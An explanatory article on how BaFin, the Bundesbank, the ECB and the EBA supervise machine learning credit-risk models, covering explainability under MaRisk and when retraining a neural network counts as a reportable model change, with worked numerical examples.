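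The Bundesbank and BaFin expected banks to do more to ensure data quality, and in particular to keep systematic bias out of the training data. Respondents all agreed that data should be as representative as possible, but saw no reason for special requirements. Some of their comments nevertheless suggest that the authorities' concern was justified. One respondent feared that banks keen to automate might feed raw variables into a model without checking whether they were relevant to the problem. Another pointed out that anonymising data to protect privacy makes them less like the real data.

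Insurers, by contrast, replied that regulatory requirements limit the data they can use, for instance because they must focus on a few singular events, and that trends make older data unsuitable for forecasting. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in all but one year in 200. If the risk is constant, a 50-year record has a 78% chance of containing no year that bad. A method that learns from many examples then has almost nothing to learn from, and testing it on withheld data does not help, because those data also lack the event.

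### What MaRisk requires under Pillar 2

BaFin now requires Pillar 2 models to be explainable. The current version of its *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (MaRisk, 2026), dated 30 June 2026, includes a module on the use of models, AT 4.3.4. The module covers quantitative methods, explicitly including artificial intelligence, that banks use in processes governed by MaRisk, such as lending, stress tests and pricing. It applies whether the bank or an outside provider developed the method. It excludes models that fall under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, and therefore internal models under Pillar 1. MaRisk does not apply to banks under direct ECB supervision.

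A bank must justify a model's assumptions, assess its suitability before use and regularly afterwards, and correct weaknesses in the data. Validation includes checking that results are accurate, stable and consistent. The bank also needs rules for overrides, in which staff replace a model's value with their own. It must ensure "sufficient" explainability as well as accuracy, especially for models with characteristics of artificial intelligence. BaFin considers a model explainable if the bank can show how its inputs affect its outputs. How much explainability BaFin expects depends on the model's complexity, importance and risks.

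As worded, this test is lenient. The SHAP values of 5 and 7 points show how debt and arrears affect one borrower's PD, but not how the two interact. BaFin prescribes neither a method nor a number of borrowers to explain, so inspectors must decide case by case what is sufficient. The German term for the relationships a bank must show, "Wirkungszusammenhänge", is more naturally read as referring to effects within the model, but it can also suggest cause and effect in the real world. A strict inspector could therefore ask for causal evidence, which the Committee says XAI cannot provide.

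The module comes from BaFin's 2023 revision of MaRisk, which implemented the EBA's 2020 guidelines on granting and monitoring loans. In question f, BaFin and the Bundesbank had asked about extending the guidelines' requirements for automated models to the rest of Pillar 2, and respondents from the banking sector considered the requirements appropriate. The module extends well beyond lending, but this does not show that the consultation caused it, since BaFin routinely uses MaRisk to implement EBA guidelines.

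The module is nevertheless likely to matter most in lending. According to the EBA's *Follow up report on machine learning for IRB models* (2023), EU institutions that used machine learning for credit risk did so mainly to assess applicants' creditworthiness.

### What the ECB expects under Pillar 1

The ECB sets out its expectations for capital models at the largest banks in its guide to internal models. In July 2025 it added a section on machine learning, after the industry asked for clarification. The section applies to all types of risk and concentrates on governance, data maintenance, mathematical methods, explainability and the use of models (ECB, 2025). The consultancy Management Solutions' summary, *guide to internal models EGIM* (2025), describes the section as the ECB's first comprehensive set of expectations for machine learning in internal models.

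The ECB said in its announcement that it wanted machine learning models to be adequately explainable and their performance to justify their complexity. BaFin and the Bundesbank had taken much the same position in 2021. Under this approach, a neural network that predicts no better than a logistic regression is hard to justify, even if explainable AI (XAI) methods explain it well. The MaRisk module calls for explainability as well as accuracy, but does not expressly require a bank to show that a complex model outperforms a simple one.

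Other parts of the guide also affect machine learning. As iason explains, a bank must document an internal model so that an independent expert can understand, replicate and assess it. Fixing the random seed makes a neural network easier to replicate but not easier to understand. If people decide the outcomes a model learns from, the bank must also check that they apply the same standards. This matters for PDs because a bank can classify a borrower as defaulted when it judges that the borrower is unlikely to pay. A model trained on inconsistent judgements would learn differences in how staff judge borrowers as well as differences in the borrowers' risk.

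The ECB (2026) streamlined its guidance in June 2026. The revised guide keeps the section on machine learning, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models*. PwC Legal's *ECB SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) reports that the ECB has stated that its supervisory expectations are not binding. But a bank that departs from them still needs the ECB's permission to use its model, and the Capital Requirements Regulation remains binding.

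The MaRisk module excludes banks' own capital models, and the ECB's guide is for banks under its direct supervision. Smaller German banks with their own capital models therefore have to rely mainly on the general wording of the Capital Requirements Regulation and the EBA's 2023 recommendations for guidance on machine learning.

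## When retraining counts as a model change

A bank with an approved neural network will eventually want to retrain it on newer data. The bank must report the retrained network to supervisors if it counts as a changed model, and may have to wait for permission before using it to calculate capital, but it does not have to wait if the retraining is only maintenance. BaFin and the Bundesbank wrote in the consultation paper that there was no clear-cut line between maintenance and a model change, and that this continually led to discussions with firms.

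While the bank waits, it keeps calculating its capital with a model it considers out of date. But without any check, the network in use may gradually turn into one that no supervisor has examined.

### The legal categories and thresholds

For IRB models, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes into three categories:

| Category | What the bank must do |
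|---|---|
| Material change | Obtain permission before using the changed model |
| Change with advance notice | Notify supervisors at least two months before use, which gives them time to object and reclassify the change as material |
| Change with later notice | Notify supervisors after the changed model is in use |

A bank classifies a change both by its nature, using lists in an annex, and by its effect on risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and other exposures weighted by risk. The bank's required capital is a percentage of these assets. A change is material if it lowers the whole group's risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5%, or those covered by the rating system by at least 15%. A decrease of at least 5% in the risk-weighted assets covered by the rating system requires advance notice.

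Suppose a banking group has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, €4 billion of which fall under its rating system for small firms. If retraining lowers that amount to €3.9 billion, the decrease is 2.5% and the bank only has to give notice afterwards, unless the annex puts the change in a higher category. At €3.7 billion, the decrease is 7.5% and the bank must give advance notice. At €3.3 billion, the decrease is 17.5% and the bank needs approval. Only decreases count, so a retrained model that requires more capital never crosses a threshold, even if it ranks borrowers very differently.

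The EU is revising these rules but had not replaced them by mid-2026. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), dated 30 March, keeps the three categories and these thresholds but rewrites the lists in the annex. In June 2026, the EBA's *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions* page still described the draft as submitted to the Commission and "not yet applicable". Separate rules on changes to market risk models took effect on 3 November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025).

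### Why retraining a network may be different

The Bundesbank warned in consideration 12 of its 2020 discussion paper that "re-training can change everything overnight". Some methods adapt to new data automatically while in use. This lets a model pick up new relationships quickly, but it can change the model's behaviour so much that supervisors have to act. The Bundesbank did not settle which adaptations need approval under Pillar 1. Whether or not approval was needed, it wanted banks to justify how often they retrain, with evidence of the advantages and processes to identify, measure and control the risks.

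In the consultation paper, BaFin and the Bundesbank said that they could not define a model change specifically for machine learning, so they gave three examples. One is a bank's first use of a machine learning method for a task, which can indicate a model change just as the first use of a traditional method can. Another is adding risk factors, which is also a model change but may be hard to recognise when the data are complex. For instance, a network that processes loan officers' reports might begin to rely on remarks about energy costs, although nobody has added a variable for them.

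Retraining was difficult to classify. The authorities compared it with updating models of counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a derivative contract defaults. Banks regularly update the probability distributions of the risk factors in these models, and supervisors generally treat this as maintenance. These models have a fairly small hypothesis space, and updating them does not fundamentally change how they turn inputs into outputs.

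When a bank retrains a neural network, even the number of layers may change. The network may learn a very different relationship between borrowers' characteristics and defaults even if the real one has shifted only slightly. After several rounds of retraining, the inputs may have entirely different weights, and the original explanations and validation may no longer apply.

Retraining can change a network substantially, but it doesn't have to. A bank can usually keep the new version closer to the old one by fixing the number of layers and starting training from the existing weights. The size of the change therefore depends partly on choices that the bank can describe in advance.

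The Bundesbank and BaFin said that when they first approve a model, they must assess how the bank will maintain it, including its continuing validation. The bank's policy for classifying changes must also take account of the method. After approval, supervisors must be able to trace routine maintenance so that they notice in time if many small changes add up to a significant one.

They also expected validators to monitor machine learning models continuously, not just once a year, and to establish how changes in a model's structure affect its output. Frequent retraining makes it unclear which version to validate. If a bank retrains every month and a full validation takes three months, the validators will report on a version the bank has already replaced.

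### The proposal to approve the learning procedure

In its reply to the BaFin and Bundesbank questionnaire, the German Banking Industry Committee proposed that supervisors look at the whole learning procedure rather than at individual parameters or the model's output. The procedure includes the settings that govern training (such as the number of layers), the way the bank tunes them, and even the choice between types of model. Under the proposal, only a change to this procedure would count as a model change.

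The Committee attached two conditions to the proposal. The bank must have validated the procedure comprehensively, including all its settings, and must constantly monitor the model's performance. The annex to the English results paper quotes the proposal but stops just before these conditions, so the proposal looks more like a request for a blanket exemption than it was.

There is a good case for the proposal. A bank could run the procedure on data up to 2012, test the resulting model on defaults in 2013, and repeat this for each later year. It would learn how a series of retrained models had performed, whereas validating a single model gives little evidence about its successors. Supervisors would examine the procedure thoroughly once and not have to review every model it produced.

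Approval of a retraining procedure means less the more freedom the procedure has. If the procedure can choose between a logistic regression and a neural network, a bank could replace one with the other without reporting a model change. Past data also cannot show how the procedure will respond to conditions absent from those data.

Monitoring is also slow, because a PD is a forecast for a full year. A bank that retrains its model every month must wait until the following January to compare its January forecasts with a full year of defaults, and by then it has retrained the model twelve times. In the meantime, it can detect some problems, such as sudden jumps in PDs, but it can't tell whether the forecasts were accurate.

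According to the results paper by BaFin and the Bundesbank, other respondents argued that training, including adjustments to its settings, should not count as a model change. One respondent would have exempted training as long as the model still met certain quality standards. Another thought that replacing one input with a very similar one should not necessarily count as a change, and suggested looking at how much weight each type of information has. Respondents also asked for clear criteria and faster approvals, since delays could put firms at a competitive disadvantage.

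The Committee considered faster approvals essential because banks' data were changing much more quickly than before. But it did not think machine learning models should need retraining more often than existing ones, and insurers in particular did not expect their risk models to need it either. Respondents saw more need for frequent retraining in areas such as fraud detection. The expectation that risk models will not need more frequent retraining weakens the case for a special exemption, at least for capital models, because a bank that retrains once a year has far fewer changes to report than one that retrains every week.

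The Committee also warned that a need for frequent recalibration can be a sign of a problem with the model. If no plausible structural change explains it, the bank should check whether the model is overfitting to temporary patterns. The Committee admitted that such patterns are hard to tell apart from real changes, and wanted validators to make this distinction a central concern. In its view, a good model can often adapt without retraining because it uses recent data as an input. For example, a model that uses the current unemployment rate can raise its PDs in a recession without any change to its parameters.

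### Three retrainings under both approaches

Suppose supervisors have approved a network that estimates PDs from a firm's debt, profits and payment history. The bank measures how much each input influences the PDs on average, for example with SHAP values, and converts the results into shares of 100%. It then retrains the network three times:

| Version | Debt | Profits | Payment history | Largest shift from previous version | Largest shift from approved version |
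|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved model | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | – |
| After retraining 1 | 42% | 33% | 25% | 8 points | 8 points |
| After retraining 2 | 34% | 36% | 30% | 8 points | 16 points |
| After retraining 3 | 26% | 39% | 35% | 8 points | 24 points |

The bank's policy might treat a shift of more than 10 points as a model change. If the bank then compares each version only with the one before, it will never report a change, even though debt has lost 24 points overall and gone from the most important input to the least important.

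BaFin and the Bundesbank wanted to be able to trace such a series of small changes. A simple way is to compare every version with the approved model. The bank would then exceed the limit at the second retraining, when debt has lost 16 points, and supervisors could ask why before the third.

Under the Committee's proposal, none of the three retrainings would be a model change, because the learning procedure stayed the same. The bank would have to report a change if, for instance, it let the procedure try networks with more layers than before. The shift away from debt would be noticed only if monitoring revealed a problem. If debt matters little in good years but a great deal in a recession, the network could perform well until a recession begins.

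The comparison with the approved model can also raise a false alarm. State aid might have made firms' debts a poorer guide to their risk, in which case the retrained network is the better model and a long approval process would delay its use. Or debt and payment history might be so closely related that the network can rely on either with almost the same results, so the shares would change a lot even though the PDs hardly changed.

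Both rules based on shares would also miss a change in the direction of an input's influence, because shares measure only its size. The shares could remain at 50%, 30% and 20% even if higher profits began to raise the PD instead of lowering it. The bank could detect this by running the same borrowers through the approved and current versions and comparing the PDs. That comparison would also expose the false alarm from two closely related inputs.

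### How the EBA's draft treats retraining

Recital 7 of the 2014 regulation exempts the "on-going alignment of the models to the calculation dataset used" if the bank follows approved methods. In its draft, the EBA applies this exemption when a bank enters new data about its current borrowers to calculate their risk weights, but not when it uses new data to develop or recalibrate the model. Recalibration is therefore a change even if only the data differ. The draft rejects a broader reading that a bank could take from the recital and that seems to favour the Committee, in which the exemption also covers retraining by an approved procedure.

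Not every retraining needs approval. If a bank recalibrates a model by adding the latest year of observations, it normally only has to notify supervisors afterwards. If it goes further, for example by adding older years that it had left out, it must notify them in advance. Changes to the weights of rating criteria also require advance notice, so retraining a neural network may require it even when the bank adds only one year of data.

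Under the draft, only fundamental changes and large reductions in risk-weighted assets need approval. One fundamental change is a switch between a simple linear model, a simple non-linear model and a more complex one, such as a random forest or neural network. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network in a rating system would therefore need approval, as would switching back later. Under the Committee's proposal, an approved procedure could have made such a switch by itself. Adding a layer to an existing neural network does not necessarily count as such a switch, because the model is complex before and after.

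A retrained model also needs approval if it fundamentally changes how borrowers rank or how they are distributed across rating grades. This test applies to the model's results, so a shift of influence between closely related inputs would not trigger it on its own. But each bank chooses its own measure and limit. The draft also doesn't specify whether the bank must compare the new version with its predecessor or with the last approved version, a choice that matters a great deal, as the three retrainings show.

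A rule against splitting one material change into several smaller ones may help determine when retraining counts as a model change. Suppose four successive retrainings each lower a rating system's risk-weighted assets by 4.5%. No single decrease reaches 5%, but together they total 16.8%, above the 15% that requires approval. Under the draft, a bank must assess "modifications of the same nature" as one change. The EBA's example is a new treatment of collateral that a bank applies first to some types and later to others. Four retrainings on data that did not exist at the outset are less clearly one change, and a bank could argue that they are separate. In case of doubt, however, it must choose the highest potential category.

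Supervisors would at least have the information to follow such a series. With each notification, a bank would have to explain how it classified the change and, where applicable, how the change affected the ranking of borrowers and their distribution across grades. The draft would thus provide some of the tracing that BaFin and the Bundesbank wanted in 2021.

Banks warned the EBA that treating recalibrations as model changes might deter them from developing machine learning models. The EBA replied that banks must apply the rules on model changes when assessing any update to a model used for capital requirements. It added that credit risk, unlike market risk, should not change often, so a model's parameters should generally be stable. A break in economic conditions, in the bank's processes or in the data might justify an update.

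The EBA was more receptive to complaints about delays. Banks supervised by the ECB reported that some approvals had taken several years, and the EBA accepted that requests for approval were taking up time that supervisors needed for other risks. Under the draft, adding a risk factor would usually require advance notice instead of approval. Relying on the capital thresholds alone would have cut the number of material changes by about 70%, but the EBA considered this excessive because a fundamental change in how a model ranks borrowers may affect capital only at a different stage of the business cycle.

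The ECB is simplifying its own approval process at the same time, according to the EBA. Under the ECB's July 2025 guide, a model's performance should justify its complexity. A network may meet this expectation when the ECB approves the model but fail to meet it after retraining.

### Retraining under Pillar 2

Banks have more freedom under Pillar 2, where they can retrain or change a model without approval. BaFin and the Bundesbank still expected them to justify the training cycle and adapt it to the model's use. Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date but leaves less time to validate and explain each version. A fraud detection model may need new data every week because criminals change their methods, while an early warning system for company loans may gain little from new data between annual accounts.

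Under MaRisk, a bank must reassess its models regularly, even if it calls an update "maintenance". If the network in the example served only as an early warning system, the bank could retrain it all three times without seeking approval, but it would have to replace the explanation prepared for the first version.
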